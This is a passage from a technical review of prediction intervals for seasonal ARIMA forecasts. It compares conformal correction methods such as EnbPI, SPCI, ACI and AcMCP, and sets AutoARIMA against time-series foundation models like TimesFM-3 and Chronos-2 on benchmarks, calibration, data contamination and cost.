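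Wang and Hyndman (2024), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, use separate lists of past forecast errors for the upper and lower limits, which allows for skewed errors. They do not prove a coverage guarantee for this method on time series. The support for it comes from Lee and Scholtes's result for stationary series and from its good performance in tests.

### Ensembles and residual quantiles

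Xu and Xie's 2020 method, EnbPI (ensemble batch prediction intervals), avoids setting aside a calibration period:

1. Draw 20 to 50 bootstrap samples of the training data and fit a model to each.
2. For every training observation, average the predictions of the models that did not use it, and record the error.
3. Average the models' predictions of the new value and add two quantiles of the recorded errors. For a 90% interval, these could be the 5% and 95% quantiles or the 2% and 92% quantiles. The method picks the pair that gives the narrowest interval.
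4. As outcomes arrive, replace the oldest errors with new ones, without refitting the models.

For EnbPI, Xu and Xie prove that coverage approaches the nominal level, even given the current predictors, as the training sample grows. They assume that the true errors are stationary, that dependence between them fades quickly enough, and that the fitted model approaches the true one. With independent errors, their upper bound on the coverage gap includes the term $12\sqrt{\log(16T)/T}$, where $T$ is the number of training observations. For 120 months this term is 3, or 300 percentage points, so the bound is useless at that sample size. Reducing the term to 5 points takes about 950,000 observations. They describe the bound as a worst case, and their simulated coverage was close to the target with far less data.

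Xu and Xie's next method, SPCI, from *Sequential Predictive Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2022), predicts the size of the next error from recent ones. They train a quantile random forest (a set of decision trees that estimates quantiles) on past errors, retrain it after each outcome, and again choose the pair of quantiles that gives the narrowest interval. To forecast several steps ahead, they train a separate forest for each horizon.

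SPCI's coverage, conditional on recent errors, also approaches the target as the history grows, if the dependence between errors is stable over time and weak enough. On wind-speed data, its 90% intervals covered 95% of outcomes and were less than half as wide as EnbPI's. Coverage was 89% in simulations with gradual drift and 87% in those with sudden changes. SPCI may help a well-specified ARIMA model less, because the model's one-step errors are nearly uncorrelated. The forest can then learn only from changes in their spread, which takes a long history.

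### Adjusting the width after each miss

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), by Gibbs and Candès, treats the miss rate as something to steer. If $\alpha$ is the target miss rate and $\alpha_t$ the rate used to compute the current interval, the update is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. With a target of 10% and their step size $\gamma$ of 0.005, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it by 0.05 points, so nine hits cancel one miss.

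The long-run miss rate approaches the target for any series, with no assumption about how the series behaves. After $T$ forecasts, the observed miss rate differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

With these settings, the limit is $181/T$. To guarantee coverage within 5 percentage points of the target, a forecaster would need 3,620 monthly forecasts, or about 300 years. A step size of 0.05 cuts this to 380 months but makes the intervals erratic. If $\alpha_t$ starts at 10%, three misses in a row push it below zero, and the next interval is infinite.

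Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on daily stock-market volatility, using forecasts from a GARCH model. Its coverage over two-year periods stayed within the range expected if hits and misses were independent. The fixed version's coverage moved far from 90% on four stocks, for instance on Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, but they chose those stocks because the fixed version failed on them.

### Using the correlation between multi-step errors

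ACI was designed for one-step forecasts, whose outcomes arrive before the next forecast. A twelve-month forecast made in January has no outcome until the following January, by which time the forecaster has issued eleven more. Wang and Hyndman's method, AcMCP (autocorrelated multi-step conformal prediction), allows for this delay and uses the correlation between the errors. For the upper limit at horizon $h$, the margin added to the point forecast is

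$$q_{t+h|t} = q^{P}_{t+h|t} + r_t\!\left(\sum_{i=h+1}^{t}(\mathrm{err}_{i|i-h}-\alpha)\right) + \tilde e_{t+h|t}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate for one side, 5% for a 90% interval, and $\mathrm{err}_{i|i-h}$ is 1 if the outcome in month $i$ exceeded the upper limit issued $h$ months earlier. The first term rises after each miss and falls slightly after each hit. The second depends on the total excess of misses so far, and the function $r_t$ makes it very large when that excess is large. The lower limit has its own version of the formula.

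The last term, $\tilde e_{t+h|t}$, is a forecast of the next error. If the ARIMA model is correct, the $h$-step error is a sum of $h$ shocks, so consecutive errors at that horizon follow a moving-average process of order $h-1$. Wang and Hyndman fit a moving-average model of this order to the past errors. They also regress each error on the errors at shorter horizons from the same origin, then average the predictions from the two models.

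In the long run, coverage at each horizon $h$ is at least the nominal level, however the series changes. This holds even if the error forecasts are poor, which affects only the efficiency of the intervals. Over $n$ forecasts, coverage can still fall short, and the bound on the shortfall includes a term of $2h/n$ for the delay. With 131 twelve-month forecasts, this term alone is 18 percentage points.

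### A benchmark on monthly sales

Sabashvili's January 2026 benchmark applies these methods and two others, eight in all, to AutoARIMA forecasts of more than 3,000 monthly sales series. The series come from several countries and cover entertainment, fashion, restaurants and electronics. All methods used their default settings, with a 90% target and a twelve-month horizon. The two additional methods are Nixtla-CP, the conformal option in the StatsForecast library, and Global-CP, which pools errors from different series and is designed to contain all twelve months at once with 90% probability.

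| Method | Reached 90% coverage? | Final rank on interval score |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon-specific calibration | Yes | 1 |
| Ordinary Gaussian intervals | Yes | 2 |
| ACI | Yes | 3 |
| AcMCP | Yes | Significantly worse than the top three |
| Global-CP | Yes | Significantly worse than the top three |
| Nixtla-CP | No | Not in the final ranking |
| EnbPI | No | Not in the final ranking |
| SPCI | No, lowest coverage | Not in the final ranking |

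In the first round, Sabashvili found no significant difference between the top three. The order in the table emerged after he added more series. The ranking uses each method's average rank across series, so it doesn't measure how much better the winner's scores were. A difference that takes thousands of series to detect may matter little for any one of them.

Horizon-specific calibration, ACI and AcMCP also used different software, AutoARIMA from R's forecast package, while the other five methods used StatsForecast. The two programs search for a model differently, so the winning method may have had better point forecasts as well as better margins. A cleaner test would give every method the same point forecasts.

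The Gaussian intervals did better here than in the M3 competition, where AutoARIMA's 90% intervals covered 86% of monthly outcomes. Heavy tails may be one reason. If shocks follow a Student's $t$ distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a Gaussian 90% interval with the correct variance covers 93.5% of outcomes one step ahead, so other faults could lower coverage by 3.5 points before it fell below 90%. Unnecessary differencing could also have widened the intervals at long horizons. Because the coverage figures are averages over all twelve horizons, high coverage at long horizons could have offset low coverage at shorter ones.

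### Why three conformal methods covered too little

EnbPI probably covers too little because its intervals don't widen with the horizon. Xu and Xie point out that, in its standard form, all the intervals in a batch of multi-step forecasts have the same width. If a twelve-month batch gets its width from one-step errors, the later intervals are far too narrow. In the airline model with coefficients of −0.4 and −0.6, a margin that covers 90% of outcomes at one month covers only 54% at twelve months, and 68% on average over the year. Sabashvili does not explain how he adapted EnbPI to twelve months, so this explanation is a guess.

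Nixtla-CP may have had too few past errors to calibrate its intervals. *pyconformal* (2026) tested a forecasting library whose conformal intervals use two calibration windows by default, giving two errors per horizon. If the errors are exchangeable, a new one is smaller than the larger of the two only two-thirds of the time. An interval based on two errors therefore cannot reach 90% coverage unless it extends beyond both. If Nixtla-CP used a similar default, its intervals would almost inevitably cover too little.

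To correct undercoverage, *pyconformal* recalibrated the intervals for each horizon at every origin, using all the errors known so far. On three real series, with about 1,390 outcomes per horizon, the recalibrated intervals were wider and reached the 90% coverage target. Recalibration took at most a tenth of a second per series because no model had to be refitted.

SPCI's intervals are probably too narrow because it estimates extreme quantiles from short monthly histories. A random forest cannot predict an error larger than any in its training data, and choosing the narrowest pair of quantiles favours ranges where past errors happened to lie close together. Wang and Hyndman also found that SPCI's intervals were too narrow at every horizon, for both monthly restaurant spending and daily electricity demand.

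### Other tests with ARIMA forecasts

The correction can also make intervals narrower. Wang and Hyndman forecast daily electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria up to seven days ahead, using a regression on temperature and working days with ARIMA errors. The model's own 90% intervals consistently covered more than 90% of outcomes, and up to four days ahead they were much wider than those from the other methods. Horizon-specific calibration narrowed them, but after September 2014 its coverage fell below 90% in many 100-day windows. AcMCP largely avoided that drop by using wider intervals.

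Their monthly test is closer to the usual seasonal ARIMA setting. It uses spending on cafes, restaurants and takeaway food in Victoria from 1982 to 2019. The point forecast averages the forecasts from an ARIMA model fitted to logs and two exponential smoothing models. Horizon-specific calibration covered more than 90% of outcomes at short horizons but less than 90% at horizons of eight months or more. The table compares AcMCP with a version of ACI whose step size Wang and Hyndman chose using the test data, which gives ACI an advantage. The lowest coverage is for the worst rolling window, and widths are in millions of Australian dollars.

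| Months ahead | Coverage, ACI | Coverage, AcMCP | Lowest coverage, ACI | Lowest coverage, AcMCP | Median width, ACI | Median width, AcMCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 90.0% | 83.3% | 65 | 63 |
| 6 | 91.6% | 90.9% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 126 | 179 |
| 9 | 86.1% | 89.8% | 68.3% | 86.7% | 162 | 169 |
| 12 | 85.5% | 91.6% | 68.3% | 83.3% | 182 | 297 |

At twelve months, AcMCP's coverage is 6 percentage points higher, but its intervals are 64% wider. If the errors were Gaussian and the widths constant, intervals 19% wider would be enough for that gain. The extra width is consistent with AcMCP's poor interval score on the sales data. The difference in coverage is also uncertain, because the 131 twelve-month forecasts overlap heavily.

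*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) reports coverage close to 90% for most methods on series simulated from simple autoregressive, ARMA and GARCH processes. When the forecasting model acquired a new systematic error, coverage fell to about 84% for split conformal prediction but stayed near 90% for ACI and EnbPI. EnbPI also had the widest intervals on the stable series, so a general tendency towards narrow intervals does not explain its low coverage on the sales data.

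Xu and Xie compared EnbPI with an ARIMA$(10,1,10)$ model on the Atlanta solar data, and the ARIMA intervals covered much too little. But the ARIMA model had no seasonal terms, although solar radiation has a strong daily cycle, and EnbPI used point forecasts from other models, such as random forests. The comparison therefore does not show how much using past errors would have improved a seasonal ARIMA model's intervals.

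### The data needed for calibration

A 95% interval twelve months ahead requires at least 19 errors from past twelve-month-ahead forecasts. If the first fit uses 48 months, the nineteenth error is available in month 78, so the method can't produce a finite interval until it has six and a half years of data. Those 19 errors also overlap, so they contain far less information than 19 independent errors would. Wang and Hyndman used 25 years of restaurant data for fitting and calibration before their test period began.

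After collecting the errors, the forecaster can refit the model to the whole history so that the point forecast still uses the latest data. The collected errors then come from models fitted to less data, so they tend to be larger than the refitted model's errors and make the intervals slightly too wide. With only four or five years of monthly sales, bootstrap or Bayesian intervals are more practical because they allow for estimation error without a calibration period. The forecaster can also pool errors across similar products after scaling them to a common size.

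### Slow reaction to breaks

Suppose an airline closes and the forecaster has 60 past errors for each horizon. A 90% interval uses the 55th smallest error as its margin, so five errors are larger. After the closure, the first five unusually large errors can replace those five while the margin stays within the range of ordinary errors. The intervals widen sharply only with the sixth. ACI with a step size of 0.005 does not speed this up much, because six misses in a row lower $\alpha_t$ only from 10% to 7.3%.

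The delay is worse at long horizons. Twelve-month intervals issued before the closure apply to the whole following year, and no later update can change them. Large errors on the list can then keep the intervals too wide for up to five years after the forecasts have recovered. A shorter list drops these errors sooner but gives a less precise margin.

### Correct on average, wrong in December

These long-run guarantees all concern average coverage, so a method can satisfy them and still miss too often every December. Calibrating December separately would require at least nine Decembers for a 90% interval and 19 for a 95% interval. In Xu and Xie's solar data, EnbPI's coverage was much worse around August than at other times, even with separate calibration for different hours of the day.

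Steering the miss rate can improve average coverage without making the individual intervals better. When Wang and Hyndman tuned ACI to hold coverage steady, they had to cap at least one limit in 12% to 89% of its intervals, depending on the dataset and horizon, often because the limit would have been infinite. They also simulated a simple autoregressive series and fitted a model of the correct form. In windows of 500 forecasts, AcMCP's coverage stayed between 88.8% and 91.2%, a narrower range than independent hits and misses would usually give. The coverage of the model's own intervals varied more. But when a model is nearly correct, most of that variation is chance, and widening the intervals after a chance run of misses does not make the next one more accurate.

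A better correction for predictable changes in spread is to scale the errors before ranking them. Gibbs and Candès divide each error in their volatility forecasts by the GARCH forecast, so the margin grows when forecast volatility is high. For monthly sales, the forecaster could divide each error by the typical size of errors in that calendar month, then rank the scaled errors from all months together to choose a margin. For a December forecast, that margin would be multiplied by December's typical error. Ten years of data give only a rough estimate of December's spread, but December's 95% quantile is even harder to estimate. The forecaster can then use the R package *conformalForecast* to compare the corrected intervals with the ARIMA model's own at each horizon over rolling windows.

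## How do the intervals compare with those of neural networks and foundation models?

The 80% intervals of the newest time-series foundation models cover about as many outcomes as AutoARIMA's and usually have better interval scores. The two sets of intervals differ most on series with a level shift in their history, where AutoARIMA's are much too wide. Adler and colleagues report a far bigger gap, with ARIMA intervals too wide on five of six datasets, but part of it probably comes from how they calculated the ARIMA intervals.

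### Where the distribution comes from

A seasonal ARIMA interval comes from a formula based on the fitted coefficients and one series' residuals. Neural networks have no such formula, so their developers produce a distribution in other ways.

Many networks output quantiles directly. For each future month, TimesFM-3 forecasts nine quantiles, from 10% to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points. Developers train such networks to minimise the pinball loss, which for the 90% quantile is lowest on average when 10% of outcomes exceed the forecast. This training does not require Gaussian errors or constant variance. But the 10% is an average over the training data, which for TimesFM-3 means more than a trillion time points from sources such as Wikipedia page views, Google searches and synthetic series, so the share of outcomes above the forecast may not be 10% for one shop's monthly sales.

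Other networks output the parameters of a distribution, such as the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian. To test how much the choice of distribution matters, Adler and colleagues kept the main body of each of five foundation models and trained new output layers for it. The Gaussian layers consistently gave intervals that were too wide. Layers that produced quantiles, a Student's $t$ or a mixture of distributions were better calibrated, with little difference between them. Heavy tails are a likely reason, since a Gaussian has to widen to allow for rare large errors, as it does in an ARIMA model.

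A network can also generate whole future paths. It draws a value at random from its forecast distribution, appends that value to the history and forecasts again. The quantiles of many such paths give the interval, as they do when a seasonal ARIMA model is simulated with random shocks. Diffusion models also generate paths, by turning random noise into a forecast step by step. Some neural intervals are calculated from past errors rather than learned, as with the LSTM in the overdose study.

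Long forecasts are a weak point for networks that can only forecast a limited number of steps at once. To forecast further ahead, some add their own median forecast to the history as if it had been observed. This discards the uncertainty in the earlier steps, whereas the ARIMA formula carries it forward through the psi weights. When Adler and colleagues extended forecasts to 256 steps by feeding earlier forecasts back, the intervals were consistently too narrow. Sampling 100 random paths gave better calibration than feeding back a few fixed quantiles, and forecasting more steps at a time also improved calibration.

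Separate quantiles for each month are not enough to forecast a total. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, point out that such quantiles leave the dependence between horizons unspecified. Suppose a shop wants the 90% quantile of its sales for the whole year, and each month's Gaussian error has the same standard deviation. That quantile is 4.4 monthly standard deviations above the expected total if the errors are independent and 15.4 above if they are perfectly correlated, even though the twelve monthly quantiles are the same in both cases. A seasonal ARIMA model also gives the correlations, as does a set of sampled paths.

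TimesFM-3 also gives no quantiles below 10% or above 90%, so its widest prediction interval is 80%. The comparisons below therefore provide little evidence about 95% intervals.

### TimesFM-3 on simulated series

Comparisons on real data cannot explain why a model does well, because nobody knows the process behind the data. Ebrahim and colleagues make this point about applied studies such as a 2026 comparison of six foundation models with seasonal ARIMA on influenza in Hong Kong. They simulated 200 series from each of nine known processes at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations) and forecast twelve steps ahead. AutoARIMA received the correct season length, while TimesFM-3 received only the raw numbers.

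The table gives the coverage of the 80% intervals and their interval scores, averaged over the four lengths. The scores are relative to the average error of a naive forecast on the history, and lower is better.

| Process | Coverage, AutoARIMA | Coverage, TimesFM-3 | Score, AutoARIMA | Score, TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One autoregressive term | 77.7% | 81.7% | 6.36 | 6.05 |
| One autoregressive and one moving-average term | 76.6% | 81.7% | 6.98 | 6.86 |
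| The same with a difference and drift | 70.6% | 70.4% | 22.03 | 21.24 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 75.6% | 84.6% | 5.65 | 5.69 |
| Seasonal exponential smoothing | 72.4% | 81.8% | 4.29 | 3.98 |
| Level shift | 98.6% | 85.9% | 7.53 | 4.55 |
| Growth that levels off | 83.3% | 84.5% | 5.17 | 4.55 |
| Intermittent demand | 83.6% | 81.8% | 4.40 | 3.54 |
| One autoregressive term, GARCH errors | 76.0% | 80.7% | 5.82 | 5.67 |

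Overall, AutoARIMA covered 79.4% of outcomes and TimesFM-3 covered 81.4%. AutoARIMA's very high coverage on the process with a level shift offset its low coverage elsewhere. Without that process, its average would be 77.0%. TimesFM-3's coverage also varied, from 58% to 92% across the 36 combinations of process and length.

The GARCH errors seem to have reduced AutoARIMA's average coverage only slightly. It was 76.0% with them and 77.7% for the similar process with constant variance, a difference close to the simulation error. Most of the shortfall in both cases must therefore have another cause, probably that the model was chosen and estimated from short series. The results by length fit this explanation. Averaged over all processes, AutoARIMA's intervals covered too little with 24 observations and reached 80% with 96. TimesFM-3 estimates no parameters from the new series, and its coverage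 stayed between 80% and 83% at every length.

Both methods' intervals covered only about 70% of outcomes on the differenced process with drift. A shock in this process eventually moves the level by 2.6 times the shock's size. A short history may not show how much a shock's effect grows, and TimesFM-3's training evidently did not make up for that.

In the level-shift series, the level jumps by ten standard deviations of the noise, 70% of the way through the history. The jump inflates AutoARIMA's estimate of $\sigma$. TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide as those of the classical methods and still covered more than 80% of outcomes. This was its clearest advantage in the simulation, with an interval score 40% better than AutoARIMA's. A forecaster who noticed the jump could get much of the same benefit by adding a regression variable for it.

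On seasonal ARIMA data, TimesFM-3 and AutoARIMA had almost equal interval scores. These scores are averages over series with two seasonal cycles, where TimesFM-3's point forecasts were much better, and series with four or more, where AutoARIMA's were much better. AutoARIMA failed to find the seasonality in two cycles, and R's version failed in the same way, so the problem is not specific to one program. Seasonal naive had a better interval score than both methods, 4.58, because it repeats last year's pattern without having to estimate it.

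AutoARIMA still outperformed TimesFM-3 on the longer seasonal series when Ebrahim and colleagues gave TimesFM-3 the month of the year as an extra input. The extra input increased TimesFM-3's error in seven of the eight seasonal settings.

For intermittent demand, where about 70% of the observations are zero, TimesFM-3's advantage comes mainly from avoiding the Gaussian distribution, which gives some probability to negative sales. Using the quantiles of past sales as the forecast gave a slightly lower pinball loss than TimesFM-3 at every length. Each month's demand in this process is independent of the last, which suits this simple method.

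### Coverage further ahead

Ebrahim and colleagues also generated the nine processes again and forecast 48 steps ahead. Coverage of the 80% intervals fell with the horizon for both methods:

| Steps ahead | AutoARIMA | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 76.0% | 78.8% |
| 13–24 | 73.9% | 77.4% |
| 25–48 | 72.0% | 76.0% |

TimesFM-3 kept its small lead in coverage, but its point forecasts became less dependable. At steps 25 to 48, its error was at worst 1.80 times that of the best method, compared with 1.41 times for AutoARIMA. These figures exclude the process whose growth levels off, on which TimesFM-3 did far worse. With 200 observations, the series had already settled near 200 when the forecast began, but TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by step 48. The two other foundation models in this test, TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2, also forecast a decline. TimesFM-3's average error on these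 series was more than three times that of AutoARIMA and more than seven times that of seasonal naive.

### Tests on real monthly series

Ebrahim and colleagues took 1,000 real monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, each with at least ten years of history, and forecast the official 18-month test period. In the table, the combination averages AutoARIMA, exponential smoothing and Theta, a classical method that extrapolates a seasonally adjusted series. TiRex, from NX-AI, and Chronos-2, from Amazon, are foundation models.

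| Method | Coverage of 80% intervals | Scaled interval score | Scaled point error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 80.1% | 4.40 | 0.916 |
| Chronos-2 | 78.3% | 4.47 | 0.917 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 81.2% | 4.53 | 0.922 |
| TimesFM-3 | 76.1% | 4.54 | 0.929 |
| Combination | 78.9% | 4.76 | 0.929 |
| AutoARIMA | 77.9% | 4.91 | 0.939 |
| Seasonal naive | 78.0% | 6.56 | 1.306 |

TimesFM-3 covered slightly fewer outcomes than AutoARIMA but had an 8% better interval score. Its point forecasts were only 1% more accurate, too little to explain the better score. Most of the gain must come from varying the width more appropriately, with narrow intervals for predictable series and months and wide ones for the rest. TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 had better scores than AutoARIMA and coverage closer to 80%, so the low coverage of TimesFM-3 is not typical of foundation models.

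A foundation model's advantage is again larger when the history is short. Given only the last 24 months of each series, AutoARIMA had a point error of 1.175 and TimesFM-3 had one of 1.046. With 48 months, the errors were 1.019 and 0.961.

A smaller test compared forecasts for January 2025 to June 2026 on 101 monthly series on the US economy from FRED-MD, a public database. AutoARIMA had the lowest average point error of all the methods, 0.540 against 0.607 for TimesFM-3, although the differences between most methods were not statistically significant. AutoARIMA's 80% intervals were too wide and covered 91.3% of the actual values, while TimesFM-3's covered 83.8%. The two methods had practically equal pinball losses, 0.241 and 0.242.

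The history for these forecasts ran from 2005 to 2024 and included the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. Large shocks in those years would have inflated AutoARIMA's estimate of $\sigma$ and widened its intervals for a calmer period. The same intervals might have been too narrow if the test period had contained a recession. All 101 series share the same 18-month test period, so the test cannot show how often that would happen.

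### Why Adler and colleagues found ARIMA intervals too wide

Adler and colleagues compared five foundation models with ARIMA and N-BEATS, an older kind of neural network that they trained on each dataset. They forecast 64 steps ahead on six datasets and used two measures of calibration:

$$\text{PCE} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{\tau}\left|\tau - \hat F_\tau\right|, \qquad \text{CCE} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{s}\left(s - \hat c_s\right).$$

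In the probabilistic calibration error (PCE), $\hat F_\tau$ is the share of outcomes at or below the forecast $\tau$ quantile, for the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9. A perfect forecast scores 0, and the worst possible score is 0.5. In the centred calibration error (CCE), $\hat c_s$ is the coverage of the interval with nominal level $s$, for levels of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. A positive CCE means the intervals are too narrow on average, and a negative CCE means they are too wide ("under-confident" in the study's terms).

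The four nominal levels average 50%, so subtracting the CCE from 50% gives the average coverage. The table shows this average coverage for the six real datasets and two simulated series.

| Data | Frequency | Average coverage, ARIMA | Average coverage, foundation models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online reviews | Hourly | 85% | 49–52% |
| Shop sales | Daily | 76% | 45–53% |
| Blood glucose | 5 minutes | 78% | 47–55% |
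| Heart rate | 1 second | 91% | 40–56% |
| Reported crimes | Daily | 84% | 49–54% |
| Patents | Monthly | 47% | 30–47% |
| Simulated Gaussian noise | – | 74% | 48–51% |
| Simulated autoregression | – | 74% | 46–52% |

The foundation models were close to 50% on most of the data, and their PCE was usually around 0.05 or less, compared with 0.12 to 0.25 for ARIMA. These results conflict with those of Ebrahim and colleagues, whose AutoARIMA intervals were slightly too narrow for most processes.

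The different nominal levels cannot explain the disagreement. Ebrahim and colleagues report 80% intervals, while the CCE also includes intervals at much lower levels. Gaussian intervals cover too much at those levels when the data have heavy tails. But even for a Student's $t$ with 3 degrees of freedom, their average coverage would be only 63%, and ARIMA's average coverage was at least 76% on five of the six real datasets.

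ARIMA's intervals were much too wide even on simulated Gaussian noise, which has no daily cycle, heavy tails or changing variance, so none of these features is needed to make the intervals too wide. Data frequency may still contribute, since the only monthly dataset is also the only one where the intervals were not too wide. High-frequency data often has long forecast horizons, and unnecessary differencing widens the intervals further with each step.

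The Gaussian noise is therefore the most informative case. ARIMA's point forecasts there were as accurate as possible, with a scaled error of 0.704 (the best achievable average is about 0.707). But its intervals were 2.03 times as wide as the range that contains the intended share of the data. Intervals exactly twice the correct width would have an average coverage of 74.8%, almost the same as the 74.4% in the study. On the simulated autoregression, the intervals were also about twice the correct width.

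Estimation error cannot double the width of an interval when the model is fitted to well over a thousand observations and has very few coefficients. The software is not an obvious cause either, because both studies used AutoARIMA from the StatsForecast library. Ebrahim and colleagues took the limits directly from the library, and their 80% intervals covered 77.7% of outcomes on a similar autoregressive process. Adler and colleagues instead calculated the quantiles by fitting a normal distribution to the forecasts. An error in the standard deviation at this step would explain the doubling. For example, if they used the distance from the forecast to a 95% limit as the standard deviation, every interval would be 1.96 times too wide. This is a guess, but it fits both simulated series.

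An error of this kind would explain nearly all of the difference on the glucose data, where ARIMA's intervals were 2.1 times as wide as the foundation models' on average, so halving them would make the widths almost equal. It would explain less of the difference for crime, where they were about three times as wide, and for reviews, where they were more than five times as wide. Heavy tails, changing variance and unnecessary differencing may all have contributed there. Doubled intervals combined with a Student's $t$ with 3 degrees of freedom would give an average coverage of 83%, close to the results for crime and reviews.

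On the patent data, ARIMA's average coverage was 47%, close to the correct 50%, but if those intervals were also twice as wide as intended, the proper ones would have covered far too little. ARIMA's PCE on patents was 0.247, its highest on any dataset, so its quantiles were badly wrong despite the near-correct average coverage. Forecasts that are consistently too high or too low could produce this combination. The horizon was also more than five years, and the study set the season length to 1, which rules out a seasonal model.

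None of this affects the study's results for the foundation models. Their coverage can be good on average but still poor in some periods, as in Cho and Matteson's test on bike rentals. Forecasters can use past errors to correct a foundation model's intervals, just as they can with ARIMA's.

### Benchmark rankings and weak baselines

The gap between foundation models and AutoARIMA looks much larger on public leaderboards than on the M4 series. Chen and Wang give scores from GIFT-Eval as of July 2026. They divide a method's pinball loss by seasonal naive's on each of 97 tasks, then take the geometric mean of the ratios. AutoARIMA scored 0.912, only 9% better than seasonal naive, while TimesFM-2.5 scored 0.490 and Chronos-2 0.485.

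Part of AutoARIMA's score may come from seasonal naive forecasts, because GIFT-Eval substitutes seasonal naive's results when a statistical method exceeds the time limit. The published files do not identify the tasks where this happened. If it happened on half of the tasks, AutoARIMA's score on the other half would be 0.83. AutoARIMA would match TimesFM-2.5 on the tasks it completed only if it had timed out on about 87% of all tasks, so the substitution is unlikely to explain most of the gap. GIFT-Eval also contains many series recorded hourly or more often, where a model with a single season length cannot describe both daily and weekly cycles.

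The top of the leaderboard changes quickly. In April 2026, IBM Research reported that its PatchTST-FM-r1 led GIFT-Eval for probabilistic forecasts among replicable, non-agentic models without data leakage. At the end of August, Jain and Sen (2026) announced in *TimesFM-3* that Google's new model significantly outperformed others across major benchmarks. These rankings mostly compare foundation models with one another, so a new leader may not have a larger advantage over a well-chosen seasonal ARIMA model.

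Some benchmarks leave out ARIMA. In *EpiCastBench*, Panja, Li and colleagues (2026) compare 15 methods, including Chronos-2 and TimesFM, on 40 epidemic datasets, but their statistical baseline is a naive forecast. They run the models largely at default settings, acknowledge that tuning could improve the results, and score only the point forecasts.

An ARIMA model can forecast better than AutoARIMA does. When Ebrahim and colleagues fitted ARIMA models with the true orders, their point forecasts beat TimesFM-3's in 15 of 16 settings with ARIMA data. With 24 observations, having to search for the orders raised AutoARIMA's error by 10 to 14% on the three non-seasonal ARIMA processes. An analyst doesn't know the true orders of a real series, but may recover some of that loss by studying it. The analyst could also take logs, since many economic series grow in proportion to their size. In the FRED-MD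 test, AutoARIMA used the raw levels.

A fairer classical baseline might be a combination of methods, since combinations have often done well in forecasting competitions. On the M4 series, the combination's interval score was 3% better than AutoARIMA's but 5% worse than TimesFM-3's. In the simulation, TimesFM-3's point forecasts were significantly better than the combination's in 27 settings and worse in 3.

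### When the test data are in the training data

A foundation model may do well on a benchmark because its training data included the test series. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Meyer and colleagues, which examined 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 foundation models. Only about 6% of the datasets were absent from the training data of all the models. An overlap of 0.1% could change the average percentage error by 8 to 29 percentage points. Seasonal ARIMA avoids this problem because it uses only the history of the series being forecast.

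Contamination can make both point forecasts and intervals look better than they are. If a model has memorised some outcomes, its errors on them are unusually small, so intervals that are too narrow for new data can still contain those outcomes.

A model can also benefit from its training data without having seen the test series. Chen and Wang warn about training data containing information unavailable at the time of the forecast. For example, TimesFM-3's training data include Wikipedia page views up to November 2023. In a test on sales from 2020, it could use patterns from the pandemic that a seasonal ARIMA model fitted to data up to 2019 could not have learned.

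Developers' statements about leakage are hard to check. For GIFT-Eval, the developers of Moirai 2.0, TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 report that no test data leaked into training. Chen and Wang note that these statements are not an independent audit. Moirai 2.0 was trained on the earlier parts of series whose later parts are in the test. This is legitimate if the two parts don't overlap, but it lets the model learn patterns specific to those series. In the study by Adler and colleagues, two of the five foundation models had been trained on the shop sales data.

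The simulated series cannot have been in any training data, but TimesFM-3's developers trained it partly on synthetic series, which may have included similar ones. Ebrahim and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing series that were equally hard to predict. TimesFM-3's advantage over AutoARIMA was 4 to 6% larger on series with level shifts, growth that levels off or intermittent demand than on series from processes that suit classical models. Training on similar series could explain the difference, but so could the fact that no ARIMA model fits these patterns.

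Among the real datasets, the FRED-MD test is the best protected against contamination, because its outcomes are later than TimesFM-3's documented training data. AutoARIMA's point forecasts did best there. That is consistent with contamination having helped the foundation models on the other datasets, but a single unusual period could produce the same result.

### Cost and licensing

AutoARIMA is now the slower method, despite having far fewer parameters. On seasonal series of 96 observations, Ebrahim and colleagues measured 2.4 seconds per series for AutoARIMA on one processor core, and 0.05 seconds for TimesFM-3 on a processor running 12 threads. Forecasting 10,000 products would take AutoARIMA six and a half hours and TimesFM-3 about eight minutes. With 12 cores, AutoARIMA would need roughly half an hour. AutoARIMA spends most of its time searching over models, so fitting one fixed model,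 such as the airline model, would be much faster.

TimesFM-3's parameters take up about 1.3 gigabytes of memory, which an ordinary computer can supply. The licence is a bigger obstacle for businesses, because Google released the parameters for non-commercial use only. The licences for TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 allow commercial use, and both models had better interval scores than AutoARIMA on the M4 series.
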